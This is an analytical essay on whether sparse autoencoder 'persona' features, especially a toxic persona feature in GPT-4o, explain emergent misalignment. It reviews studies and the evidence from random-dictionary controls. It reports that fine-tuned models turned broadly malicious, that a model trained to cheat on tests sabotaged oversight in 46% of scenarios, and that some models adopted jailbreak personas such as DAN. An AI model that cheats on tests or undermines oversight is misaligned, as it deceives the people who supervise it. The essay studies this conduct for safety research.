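The pre-training passages that activate feature #10 most are mainly quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it is most active on passages users flagged as offensive and on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The vocabulary items closest to its direction include "killing", "attackers" and "executions". When the researchers amplified it, GPT-4o answered in the style of a comically evil character.

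Most of this would also fit a feature for toxic language that involved no character. The jailbreaks provide a better test, because only some of them work by giving the model a new personality. Others ask for the same harmful material under a pretext, such as historical research. Wang and colleagues collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary requests, and used another model to identify the persona jailbreaks. Among the jailbreaks, these activated #10 most strongly. This comparison resembles the Catwoman control in the Halle Berry experiment but is less clean, because persona jailbreaks may also differ from the others in wording. The researchers concluded that #10 represents a simulated character with consistent traits rather than a single trait.

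The next three features all involve sarcasm. Feature #89 is active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice, #31 on satire and sarcasm in reported speech, and #55 on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. In chat logs, all three are most active when a user has told the model to be sarcastic. Part of their effect on the misalignment score may be due to the grading rules, under which a harmful answer, such as a recommendation to rob a bank, counted as misaligned even if the model seemed to be joking.

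The other six features, with labels such as "understatement", "scathing review" and "first person narrative", have weaker effects, and several sound more like styles or genres than characters. The best cases for persona features in this study are therefore #10 and, with some reservations, the three sarcasm features.

### How well the toxic persona feature detects misalignment

The increase in #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across all nine subjects, and a single prompt was enough. This strongly supports the information claim. The researchers had ranked features by their increase in the nine models with insecure code or obviously wrong advice, so the success of #10 on those models is partly a result of how it was chosen. However, the models trained on subtly wrong advice were not used in the ranking, and #10 identified them too.

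Feature #10 also gave an early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, the feature's average activation rose noticeably with as little as 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Mild misalignment appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The activation may have risen first because an average can rise by a small amount, whereas an answer counts as misaligned only if the grader gives it one of the two worst marks on a five-point scale. A model could therefore become slightly more villainous before any of its answers counted as misaligned.

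Training models to cheat on programming tests also raised #10, although the main misalignment score stayed at 0%. In this case, other tests did find misbehavior. GPT-4o trained to cheat sabotaged oversight in 46% of the relevant scenarios, compared with 23% for a version trained on honest solutions.

The perfect separation has one apparent exception. Some models fine-tuned on human-written text gave answers that the grader marked as misaligned, although #10 was not very active in them. One of these models, trained on harmless Python functions, gave 2% misaligned and 8% incoherent answers. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon, partly because #10 is inactive. That reason would be circular on its own, but they also found that harmless human data produced almost as much of this misbehavior as bad human data, and that the misbehavior rose and fell with incoherence. Their interpretation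 is reasonable, although it means that #10 detects a particular kind of misalignment and not every harmful answer.

### Different features produce different misbehavior

If each of the ten features just made GPT-4o generally bad, steering with any one should produce roughly the same mix of bad behavior. Wang and colleagues tested this with a broader set of 179 prompts. The table gives the percentage of bad answers in five categories, for GPT-4o steered with each of the top four features and for two fine-tuned models.

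| | #10 toxic persona | #89 sarcastic advice | #31 sarcasm/satire | #55 sarcasm in fiction | Trained on obviously bad health advice | Trained on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main misalignment score | 57 | 43 | 38 | 23 | 60 | 20 |
| Illegal recommendations | 54 | 76 | 43 | 78 | 96 | 14 |
| Factual errors | 0 | 0 | 22 | 18 | 84 | 12 |
| Invented facts | 16 | 38 | 81 | 71 | 100 | 68 |
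| Satirical or absurd answers | 1 | 18 | 39 | 59 | 4 | 2 |

The features have different effects. Amplifying #10 leads to illegal recommendations but no factual errors, while amplifying #31 leads to both. Differences in steering strength can't explain this, because #10 has the highest main score and the lowest rate of factual errors. The villain that #10 produces seems malicious but factually accurate, as one would expect of a character.

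The fine-tuned models are harder to explain on this view. None of them behaves like GPT-4o steered with a single feature. The model trained on bad health advice made factual errors in 84% of cases, while steering with any one of the ten features produced them in no more than 22%. Fine-tuning must have changed something besides the activity of a single persona feature. This isn't surprising, since the training data consisted of wrong answers.

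A combination of features might explain the behavior better. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate #31 and #55, whereas subtly wrong advice tended to activate #249, the understatement feature. Models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more satirical answers, as one would predict from the effect of #55. Wang and colleagues call this suggestive, and they compared only one fine-tuning run per dataset. They think a proper explanation may require tracing how the features interact with one another and with the model's inputs and outputs.

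### The amplification account

Wang and colleagues state the villain explanation of emergent misalignment in terms of internal representations. They claim that the model forms representations of malicious characters during pre-training and that fine-tuning on bad answers amplifies them. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains this account in plain language.

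A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose a model answers as a helpful assistant 98% of the time and as a villain 2% of the time. On questions about car brakes, the assistant gives dangerous advice in 1% of its answers and the villain in 50%, so the probability of dangerous advice is about 2%. If training on such advice raises the villain's share to 50%, that probability rises to about 26%. Suppose the villain also suggests a crime in 60% of its answers about money, and the assistant never does. The probability of a criminal suggestion on questions about money would then rise from about 1% to 30%, although no training example was about money.

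The model could also have learned to give bad advice about brakes and nothing else, so the amplification account needs a reason why training favors the broader change. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) provides one by comparing the representations of general and narrow misalignment. The general representation achieved a lower loss, was more robust to perturbations and had more influence on the model's predictions for pre-training text.

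Wang and colleagues also tested whether strengthening #10 helps a model fit wrong answers. They steered the original GPT-4o with #10 and measured its cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the training answers. The loss fell on every dataset of wrong answers and rose on almost every dataset of correct ones. Fine-tuning on wrong answers can therefore lower the loss by activating #10, even if nothing else in the model changes. They report this result only for #10, and other directions might lower the loss as much or more.

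Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its answers, provides a different sort of evidence. The fine-tuning datasets contain thousands of complete bad answers, from which a model could in principle copy a villain's manner. A score carries much less information, yet o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, became broadly misaligned when the researchers rewarded it for bad answers. They suggest that general misalignment is easy to specify because the model already has a representation of it.

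Reasoning models also write a chain of thought before they answer, and some chains of thought from misaligned models named the model's character. One described the model as having a "bad boy" persona, and others mentioned "AntiGPT" or "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak character. Depending on the model, about 3% to 8% of the chains of thought mentioned a persona other than ChatGPT, with higher rates in the models rewarded for bad advice. These statements don't depend on an SAE, so they can't be an artifact of the decomposition. They support the idea that a misaligned model sometimes takes on a character, but don't connect that character to any particular feature.

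If emergent misalignment were merely the loss of safety training, that would count against this account. To check, researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Further fine-tuning on about 200 good examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code, which suggests that the original fine-tuning had shifted the balance between existing behaviors rather than rebuilt the model's character. When the good examples were about health instead of code, the activation of feature #10 fell but remained above its original level.

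Fine-tuning that strengthens one persona might also weaken another. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* uses the same SAE to examine the features whose activity fell most after fine-tuning. The largest fall was in a feature that is active on instructional web pages and, in chats, most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought every misaligned model below 1% on both misalignment and incoherence, which no other feature achieved. This "assistant persona" feature is in some ways a more convincing unit than #10, because its activity in chats peaks at a specific point, when the model starts to speak as the assistant.

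### Selection and steering

Researchers picked the ten features out of 1,000 for their effect on misalignment, so that effect is expected. We learn more from results that the selection didn't guarantee, such as the features' different behavior profiles and the effect of subtracting them from misaligned models. Perhaps the surprising result is that a search based on numbers alone found features that people could readily interpret as villains and sarcastic advisers.

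The search also did not depend entirely on the test questions. When the researchers ranked features using only prompts from the fine-tuning datasets, the toxic persona feature and the three main sarcasm features were still among the top 100. The researchers would still have needed some test of behavior to identify these as the features that mattered.

Steering is an imprecise way to identify units, because a direction can change a behavior without being the representation that normally produces it. For example, one of the ten features that did most to repair the misaligned models is active on obituaries and other sad news. Amplifying it may make a model more somber and careful, but that is not good evidence that GPT-4o normally stays aligned by adopting the persona of an obituary writer.

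Adding feature #10 to the original GPT-4o shows that its later layers can turn this direction into villainous speech, which is good evidence that the relevant machinery existed before any fine-tuning on bad data. But the experiment adds the same large amount to every token, which may not resemble anything that happens in normal operation. Subtracting #10 from misaligned models is a better test of whether the model uses the feature, since it targets activity that fine-tuning has increased. However, it also subtracts a fixed amount from tokens where the feature was inactive, so it can push the model past zero and into the opposite direction. Ablation would be a more direct test because it avoids this problem.

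Wang and colleagues describe their own case as relatively straightforward. They already knew which misbehavior to look for, and a grader could easily detect it. The fine-tuning was also brief, so a dictionary from the base model was likely to fit the fine-tuned model, and the misaligned representations were likely to be among the largest changes. Success under these conditions is weaker evidence that SAE features would be the right units for a subtle change in character after months of training.

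### One dictionary

The study's appendix lists the settings of one SAE at one layer and doesn't report retraining it with a different seed, dictionary size or dataset. So every result about #10 concerns a latent in that particular SAE.

Keeping the dictionary fixed also makes it harder to tell whether fine-tuning amplifies personas from pre-training or adds something new, because an SAE trained on the base model has no feature for anything that fine-tuning creates. Suppose fine-tuning added a new direction whose cosine with #10 was 0.3. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Each unit of activity along the new direction would then look like roughly 0.3 units of #10, and the rest would go to other features or to the reconstruction error. Model diffing would show an increase in an old feature when the model had learned something new.

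This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the original GPT-4o already responds to steering with #10. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) adds some independent support. Drake and Eberstadt moved a misalignment direction into a Qwen2.5-32B model that shared only pre-training with the source, and 2.83% of its answers became misaligned. However, they found that whether fine-tuning uses the direction depends on the training method, so amplifying an existing persona may not be the only way a model becomes misaligned.

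The ten features also overlap somewhat. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions nearly always have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03. The highest cosine among the ten is 0.34, between sarcastic advice (#89) and "what not to do" (#340), and #31 and #55 have a cosine of 0.33. Wang and colleagues conclude that the sarcasm features are significantly more alike than random features but are not equivalent.

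A cosine of 0.34 is far from 1, so the features are not copies of each other, and their different effects on behavior suggest that the distinctions between them matter. But the average of features #89, #31, #55 and #340 has a cosine between 0.63 and 0.69 with each of the four, compared with 0.5 if they were all perpendicular. The four therefore share some "sarcasm" component, which a different dictionary might have made a separate feature.

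The toxic persona feature is more distinct, with a cosine of 0.20 to #89 and at most 0.17 to the others. This makes it the study's strongest candidate for a single, separate unit. But without a second SAE, we cannot tell whether another dictionary would contain the same feature, split it into features for several kinds of villain, or merge part of it with sarcastic advice.

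## The view that features are produced by the decomposition method

A skeptic can accept all of Wang and colleagues' measurements and still doubt that the toxic persona feature is a unit of GPT-4o. SAE training rewards reconstructing each activation vector from a few directions, so it yields a list of sparse features for almost any data, whether or not the network that produced the data uses such parts. Researchers then search the list for features they can name, and among 2.1 million they are bound to find some. On this view, "villain" has its own feature because of the sparsity rule and the choice of text.

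### A model that draws animals

A thought experiment from online debates about SAEs shows how this could happen. Suppose a network draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers reduce the request to about fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers turn those numbers into a picture using only geometry. The second half draws a giraffe when the numbers take certain values, but nothing in it stands for "giraffe".

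If researchers trained an SAE on the second half, using requests for far more than fifty kinds of animal, the dictionary would probably contain a "giraffe" feature and an "elephant" feature, and a larger dictionary might contain "fat giraffe". A simplified case with three variables shows why. Suppose a giraffe has size 2, neck length 2 and spottiness 1. With one direction per variable, the SAE needs three active features, whose coefficients add up to 5. With a single direction of length one pointing toward (2, 2, 1), it needs one feature with a coefficient of √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. Both reconstructions are exact, so the total loss is lower with the single giraffe feature because its L1 penalty is smaller.

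This giraffe feature would pass many of the usual tests. It would be active on giraffes, and people would agree on its label. Even steering would work, because adding the giraffe direction raises size, neck length and spottiness together, and the later layers would draw the result. But the feature would be a misleading guide to what the network can do. Someone who set the fifty numbers by hand to a unicorn's values would get a unicorn, even if the training data contained no unicorns and the dictionary had no unicorn feature.

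The toxic persona feature (#10) could be a combination of several variables that the model represents separately. Perhaps GPT-4o's later layers use separate variables for hostility, crudeness and disregard for rules. Fictional villains tend to score high on all three, so an SAE could reduce its sparsity penalty by representing the combination with one feature. Steering with #10 would then produce a villain, as it did, even though the model has no single unit for villains.

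Sparsity is more plausible in language models than in the thought experiment's imaginary network. That network has one task, so all fifty variables matter for every input. A language model has a huge number of tasks but performs very few of them at once, so variables for different tasks are sparse, even if the variables within one task are not. The mood of a Latin verb, for example, is irrelevant in the middle of a computer program. The dictionary is also limited in size, so an SAE that has to cover every task may do better with fifty shared animal traits than with a thousand separate animals.

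This reply works well for topics like Latin grammar but less well for personas, because character traits are almost always present in a text. In that respect, they seem more like furriness and size than the mood of a Latin verb.

### Features of the model and features of the data

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, makes the general argument that decomposing activations is likely to reveal features of the activations rather than of the model. One of its examples is activation vectors that lie along a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE with 500 features can approximate the curve well by giving each tiny segment its own feature. The model's own computation might use a quite different set of directions to represent the same curve, and a good reconstruction wouldn't reveal the mismatch.

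The interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim similarly distinguishes a model's features from an SAE's features. A model's features are the units of its computation, and researchers should be able to recognize them from the weights, without a large dataset. This is possible in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, where the weights visibly line up with the feature directions. An SAE's features are whatever compresses a particular collection of activation vectors well. They may coincide with the model's features, but training an SAE doesn't guarantee this.

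Heimersheim gives the example of a model trained on text that excludes Wikipedia. If researchers then train an SAE on the model's activity while it processes Wikipedia, they may well find a feature for Wikipedia's citation style, although the model never had a reason to set aside a direction for it. He is worried about features that appear only because a concept is common in the SAE's training data, which is a separate problem from an SAE missing concepts absent from that data.

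Another of his examples is closer to how persona features are used in practice. Suppose an SAE trained on a model playing the strategy games Civilization and Risk contains a "strategic deception" feature, but the model actually uses a broader "power dynamics" feature, and the deceptive moves in those games happen to cluster together. A monitor built on the deception feature would work in the games but miss deception elsewhere. Likewise, a monitor built on #10 might catch the kinds of villains that appear in the SAE's training text but miss others.

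Heimersheim proposed a test to find out which kind of feature an SAE has learned. Someone receives five real SAE features and five made-up ones with similar properties, and has to say which are real. The person may examine the model and use a single prompt, but not a dataset. If the real features belong to the model, the model should process them differently from the made-up ones.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured such a difference. Superposition creates interference, so a network that computes with overlapping features should have some way to suppress small errors while preserving real signals. It should then respond more to a push along one of its own feature directions than to an equally large push along a mixture of two. The researchers rotated activation vectors at an early layer by increasing angles and recorded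 how much the activity near the end of the model changed. For a push with components *v*₁ and *v*₂ along two candidate directions, they modeled the response as a function of

*w*₁|*v*₁|^*p* + *w*₂|*v*₂|^*p*,

where the weights *w* allow for one direction being more sensitive than the other. If *p* = 2, the model gives no special treatment to these two directions. If *p* is larger, mixtures have less effect. With equal weights, an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*) times as large as a pure push to have the same effect. That factor is 1 for *p* = 2 and about 1.05 for *p* = 2.3.

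Directions found by contrasting prompts that differ in one concept, such as gender or programming language, had a *p* of about 2.3 across six models. SAE directions had a lower *p*, but still above 2. Random directions had a *p* of about 2, as did principal components (the directions along which the activity varies most).

The result counts against blanket skepticism, because the model responds differently to SAE directions than to arbitrary ones. But the difference is small, and the researchers tested SAE directions only in Gemma-2-9B, using the 33 most active features at layer 2. In a toy network with known features, *p* fell toward 2 as the tested directions turned away from the true ones. So *p* should be slightly above 2 if SAE directions point roughly, but not exactly, at the model's own units.

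### Networks that have learned nothing

If an SAE can produce nameable parts from almost anything, it should be able to produce them from an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of Pythia with random weights. Some of these versions had weights drawn at random with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and others had Pythia's weights from before its first training step.

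The researchers scored 100 features from each SAE by automatic interpretation. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in passages activated the feature. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores were close to chance only in a control where the researchers replaced each token's input vector with new random noise every time the token appeared.

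Some readers compared this to a brain-imaging study in which a scan of a dead salmon seemed to show brain activity. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, one commenter points out that the random networks' features mostly respond to a single token. Such features are the easiest to describe and predict, so they get high scores without being interesting. Bricken and colleagues had already run a similar control on their one-layer model in 2023. They found many single-token features, as well as features they couldn't interpret, which were active on seemingly arbitrary mixtures of contexts. They concluded that training gives a model's activity a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

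Heap and colleagues found the same difference when they measured how widely a feature's activity spreads across tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the random networks, it was generally lower and did not show this increase. The gap in interpretation scores was also larger in the smallest models. They cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, and they say their own result doesn't show that SAEs fail to capture what a model has learned.

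The features from a random network also may not be fictitious. Language is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from most passages, and a random network preserves some of that sparsity. Suppose the input vector is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a sparse list of coefficients and the columns of *D* are directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which changes the directions but not the coefficients, so an SAE could correctly recover the coefficients from the output. In further experiments, Heap and colleagues found that small random networks with nonlinear layers may also make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect explains the results for full transformers.

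A persona feature that detects villains by the words of their threats supports the claim that the network's activity carries information about the input, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything about character. Even an untrained network's activity could carry enough information about those words to separate threats from recipes. It is harder to explain how a random network could yield a feature that is more active on persona jailbreaks than on other jailbreaks, or one that is active on sarcastic bad advice written in ordinary words. Those results are better evidence of learning than a high interpretation score.

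### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. Before that, they tested whether SAEs recover known features. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 at a time into artificial activation vectors. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, so its settings matched the data.

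In the more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance in the vectors, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most frequent ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct the vectors fairly well even when most of its dictionary is wrong.

The exception was TopK, the type that Wang and colleagues used for GPT-4o. It recovered 43% of the directions in this version. In a simpler version, where all directions were equally common, it recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 directions, while one of the other types recovered only three. This is weak evidence that the toxic persona feature is real, because Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs had no similar advantage over random baselines on a real model. They attribute the good recovery to the artificial setup. However,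 that setup was very crowded, with 20 active directions in 100 dimensions. Wang and colleagues' SAE had 64 active features in a space that presumably has thousands of dimensions, which should reduce interference.

For the tests on real activity, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with three baselines:

- In the **frozen decoder**, every feature keeps a random direction throughout training, and only the rule for when it is active can change.
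- In the **soft-frozen decoder**, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the **frozen encoder**, each feature responds to a random projection of the activity, and training adjusts only its threshold and its output direction.

In the main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 on automatic interpretation, and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. On sparse probing, which measures how well a single feature can detect a concept such as a profession or a language, the baselines scored 0.69 and the SAEs 0.72. On causal editing, the baselines scored 0.73 and the SAEs 0.72. Causal editing tests whether swapping feature values can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

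These baseline scores don't all come from the same baseline. The table gives averages over three training runs for one SAE type on Gemma-2-2B.

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
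| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE in probing but is far behind in editing. The soft-frozen decoder trails in probing and matches the trained SAE in editing. Across all models, layers and SAE types, the fully trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and in 20 of 30 on editing, so "match" is generous. The gaps are still surprisingly small for dictionaries with random parts.

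A soft-frozen SAE can also learn a good deal about where the features are. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its decoder directions have practically no chance of pointing exactly at a given feature, but they can point partly toward one. For example, a direction made of 0.8 times its random starting point and 0.6 times a perpendicular feature direction has length one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and it satisfies the constraint. Its cosine with the feature is 0.6, whereas two unrelated directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions nearly always have a cosine between −0.06 and 0.06.

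Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the largest possible lean to about 0.31, but the editing score dropped only from 0.73 to 0.68. A small lean may therefore be enough for this test, so successful editing doesn't prove that a direction is exactly right.

One might object that SAE features were only supposed to be meaningful in groups. Korznikov and colleagues answer that researchers label and steer individual features, as Wang and colleagues did with feature #10. They add that even when a probe can use five features, the best baseline in each comparison stays within about 8% of the trained SAE. They present their findings as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs. That seems right, since a test that can't separate trained features from random ones leaves open whether the trained ones are real.

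### An audit of the benchmarks

A near-tie between trained and random dictionaries is less surprising if the tests are poor. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. For part of the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features. Chanin also included an oracle, which a good test should rank first because its directions were the true features and it always gave them their exact values.

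The spurious correlation removal test starts with a biased classifier, such as one that partly relies on gender to predict a profession. It then removes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. The perfect oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on this test, and when 50 or more features were removed, better SAEs tended to get worse scores. On another test, targeted probe perturbation, SAEs scored lower the longer they had trained. Chanin recommends using neither test. Sparse probing tracked the true quality of the artificial SAEs reasonably well.

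Chanin also deliberately damaged a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One version had a shuffled decoder, so each feature was active on the same tokens but had another feature's direction. Another version had entirely random weights and a threshold adjusted to keep the average number of active features the same.

| | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (five features) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
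| Automatic interpretation | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The fully random SAE did worse on all six measures, including the three not in the table. This fits the results of Korznikov and colleagues, whose baselines each trained at least part of the SAE. The fully random SAE still scored 0.74 on probing, high enough that someone without the comparison might take it for a weak but meaningful SAE.

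Shuffling the decoder made no difference to probing or automatic interpretation, because both depend only on when a feature is active. Most of the evidence for a persona feature's label has the same limitation, since it comes from passages that activate the feature. Steering depends only on the feature's direction, so it tests a different part of the feature. Feature #10 is active on the speech of villains, and adding its direction produces villainous speech, so the two kinds of evidence agree. Shuffling the decoder would almost always remove that agreement. The agreement supports #10 more strongly than either result alone, although the giraffe feature in the drawing network would also pass this test.

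Trained dictionaries do clearly outperform random ones on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaced an SAE's encoder with a random one of the same width, 131,072 features, and weighted rare features more heavily in both versions. On three biomedical matching tasks, the trained SAE led by 0.10 to 0.13 in mean reciprocal rank, a score that is 1 when the correct match always comes first. The random dictionary did worse than the original activation vectors. However, its features were active less evenly than the trained SAE's, and 11% were never active in the calibration sample, which may account for part of the gap.

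### What a random control for a persona feature would look like

An average over a dictionary's features is weak evidence about one unusually strong feature. Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 randomly chosen features per SAE. A random sample of 200 from Wang and colleagues' dictionary would have about a 0.1% chance of including any of their ten main features. Feature #10 could be a real unit even if most of the dictionary were arbitrary, or the reverse. A control for persona features therefore has to repeat the search that found them, not just compare typical features.

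To run the random-dictionary control, researchers would freeze 2.1 million random directions, train only the encoder on GPT-4o's activity, and repeat the whole search, from model diffing to steering. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, the best of these directions would have a cosine of only about 0.05 with any given villain direction, so steering along it would move the model about a twentieth as far in the villain direction as steering along the villain direction itself. If the search still produced features that made GPT-4o malicious, the effect of #10 would look much less special. A soft-frozen decoder would be a poor control because training could turn its directions toward the villain direction.

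Researchers could also train an SAE on the activity of a randomized network and look for the feature that best detects villains. If that feature did as well as #10 on new passages, including some with polite villains, #10's detection results could be explained without a learned persona. Steering the randomized network for malice would be meaningless, because it can't write coherent text.

The choice of random direction also matters for steering. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), a study of SAE features for personal information, points out that a direction chosen uniformly at random is almost perpendicular to the region where a model's activity normally lies, so steering along it may disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the concept under test. Its baseline instead uses 20 other active features from the same dictionary, at the same tokens and with the same strength.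 Lee and Heimersheim, in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, likewise found that the effect of SAE reconstruction errors no longer looked abnormal when they used a better random baseline.

No published study seems to have repeated the full persona search with a random dictionary or a randomized network. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, come closest to systematic controls. They compared Gemma-3-4B's features when it answered as an assistant, played one of four assigned characters, such as a janitor or a dog, or wrote a story. They dropped features that stopped being active when they reworded the instructions, for example from "You are" to "Respond as", and features that had no consistent effect in steering. Each of three layers had about 12,000 to 31,000 active features, of which 108 to 225 remained after these and other filters. The rewording test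 rules out features that merely track a fixed phrase. But the features come from published SAEs trained on real activity, so the study doesn't show how many features from a random dictionary would pass the same filters.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's method could test a persona feature's boundaries more directly. Researchers could push a model along its toxic persona direction, its sarcastic-advice direction and mixtures of the two. A *p* well above 2 would suggest that the two directions are special in the model itself, while a *p* of about 2 would suggest that the boundary between them came from the dictionary. Only OpenAI can run this test on GPT-4o, but Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models, where anyone could try it.

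## The view that a region or subspace is real and single features are one way to divide it

One can accept that GPT-4o represents characters and uses those representations while doubting that the boundary between the toxic persona feature and its neighbors is part of the model. On this middle view, GPT-4o uses a persona subspace, made up of several directions and all their combinations, and many different sets of SAE features can describe that subspace equally well. The information and use claims would then be true of the subspace, but the uniqueness claim would be false of any single feature within it.

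### Two dictionaries for one plane

Suppose a model's persona activations are vectors of length one in a plane, equally common at every angle. One SAE learns directions at 0°, 120° and 240°. A second SAE, trained from a different seed, learns directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either SAE can reconstruct every vector perfectly using one or two features with positive coefficients, because every vector lies on a learned direction or between two neighboring ones.

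The L1 penalty doesn't favor either dictionary. If a unit vector makes an angle φ with the direction midway between its two neighboring features, their coefficients add up to 2 cos φ. This sum falls from 2 at the midpoint to 1 along either feature. Its average over all angles is about 1.65 in both dictionaries, although different vectors count as simple in each.

| Angle of the vector | First dictionary (0°, 120°, 240°) | Second dictionary (60°, 180°, 300°) |
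|---|---|---|
| 0° | One feature, sum 1 | Two features, sum 2 |
| 30° | Two features, sum 1.73 | Two features, sum 1.73 |
| 60° | Two features, sum 2 | One feature, sum 1 |

A real encoder would only approximate these coefficients, but the approximation would be equally good for both dictionaries, because the second is a rotation of the first and rotation doesn't change the distribution of the data.

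The individual features nevertheless match poorly. Each direction in the first dictionary is 60° away from the two closest directions in the second, so its nearest match has a cosine of 0.5. A researcher who compared these dictionaries feature by feature would conclude that nothing had reappeared, even though both describe the same plane perfectly. This is the worst case. If every training run picked a rotation at random, the nearest match would have an average cosine of about 0.83. The title of Gerasimov and colleagues' paper, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, describes the pattern that the middle view predicts.

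Suppose the direction for a sly villain is at 60°. Researchers with the second dictionary would find one feature for this character and might report a villain persona. Researchers with the first would instead find a mixture of two features, which they might label "cruelty" and "wit". Both groups could detect the villain and steer the model toward it, and neither would have made a mistake.

The tie depends on the data being evenly spread. If 10% of the vectors lay exactly at 0°, 120° or 240° and the rest remained evenly spread, the average sum would be 1.59 for the first dictionary and 1.69 for the second. Training would then tend to produce the first. A feature that recurs is therefore some evidence that the activity clusters in that direction. The cluster might still come from the text, for instance because novels contain many villains of one type, rather than from the model treating that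 direction specially.

### When a concept is a curve or a surface

The activation vectors for a concept can lie along a curve or a curved surface rather than fill a flat plane. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study these shapes, which they call manifolds, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors for the days of the week form a loop, and those for colors lie on a bowl-shaped surface. These shapes affect the model's behavior. When the researchers moved the activity gradually from the average position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's next-word probabilities also changed smoothly.

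Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways an SAE can represent a loop. In capture, a small, fixed group of features spans the space that contains the loop, and their coefficients vary around the loop. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch, so for a loop of days there might be one feature per day. In dilution, many overlapping and partly redundant features represent the loop together. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on artificial data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. Capture was best when about four features were active at a time. Fewer active features led to shattering, and more led to dilution.

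On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers trained SAEs of five types and analyzed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. With every type, reconstructing a shape well took many more features than the shape has dimensions. To represent years, most of the SAEs learned some features for the final digit, which were active every ten years, and others for the decade. A feature that is active on 1957, 1967 and 1977 is easy to label, but the label doesn't show that the model represents years as a continuous line.

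Bhalla and colleagues also prove that capture is guaranteed for a shape in a *k*-dimensional space if *k* of the SAE's directions span that space and every pair of directions in the dictionary has an absolute cosine below 1/(2*k* − 1). For a plane, the limit is 1/3. Two of Wang and colleagues' persona features have a cosine of 0.34, slightly above that limit, so the theorem doesn't guarantee capture in their SAE, even for a plane. Capture could still occur, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

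If persona features are local patches of a larger shape, that could help explain some known problems with SAEs. SAEs trained with different seeds could find different but equally valid sets of patches. Steering with a single feature could fail because it moves activations in a straight line, off the curved surface where they normally lie. This may partly explain why strong steering produces nonsense, although a large enough push in almost any direction would probably do the same.

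Bhalla and colleagues also identified the features that belong to one shape by looking at patterns of joint activity. Features that capture a shape together tend to be active together, while those that cover separate stretches of it tend not to be active at the same time. Cosine similarity didn't work for this because features for different parts of a surface can point in quite different directions. The activity-based method recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

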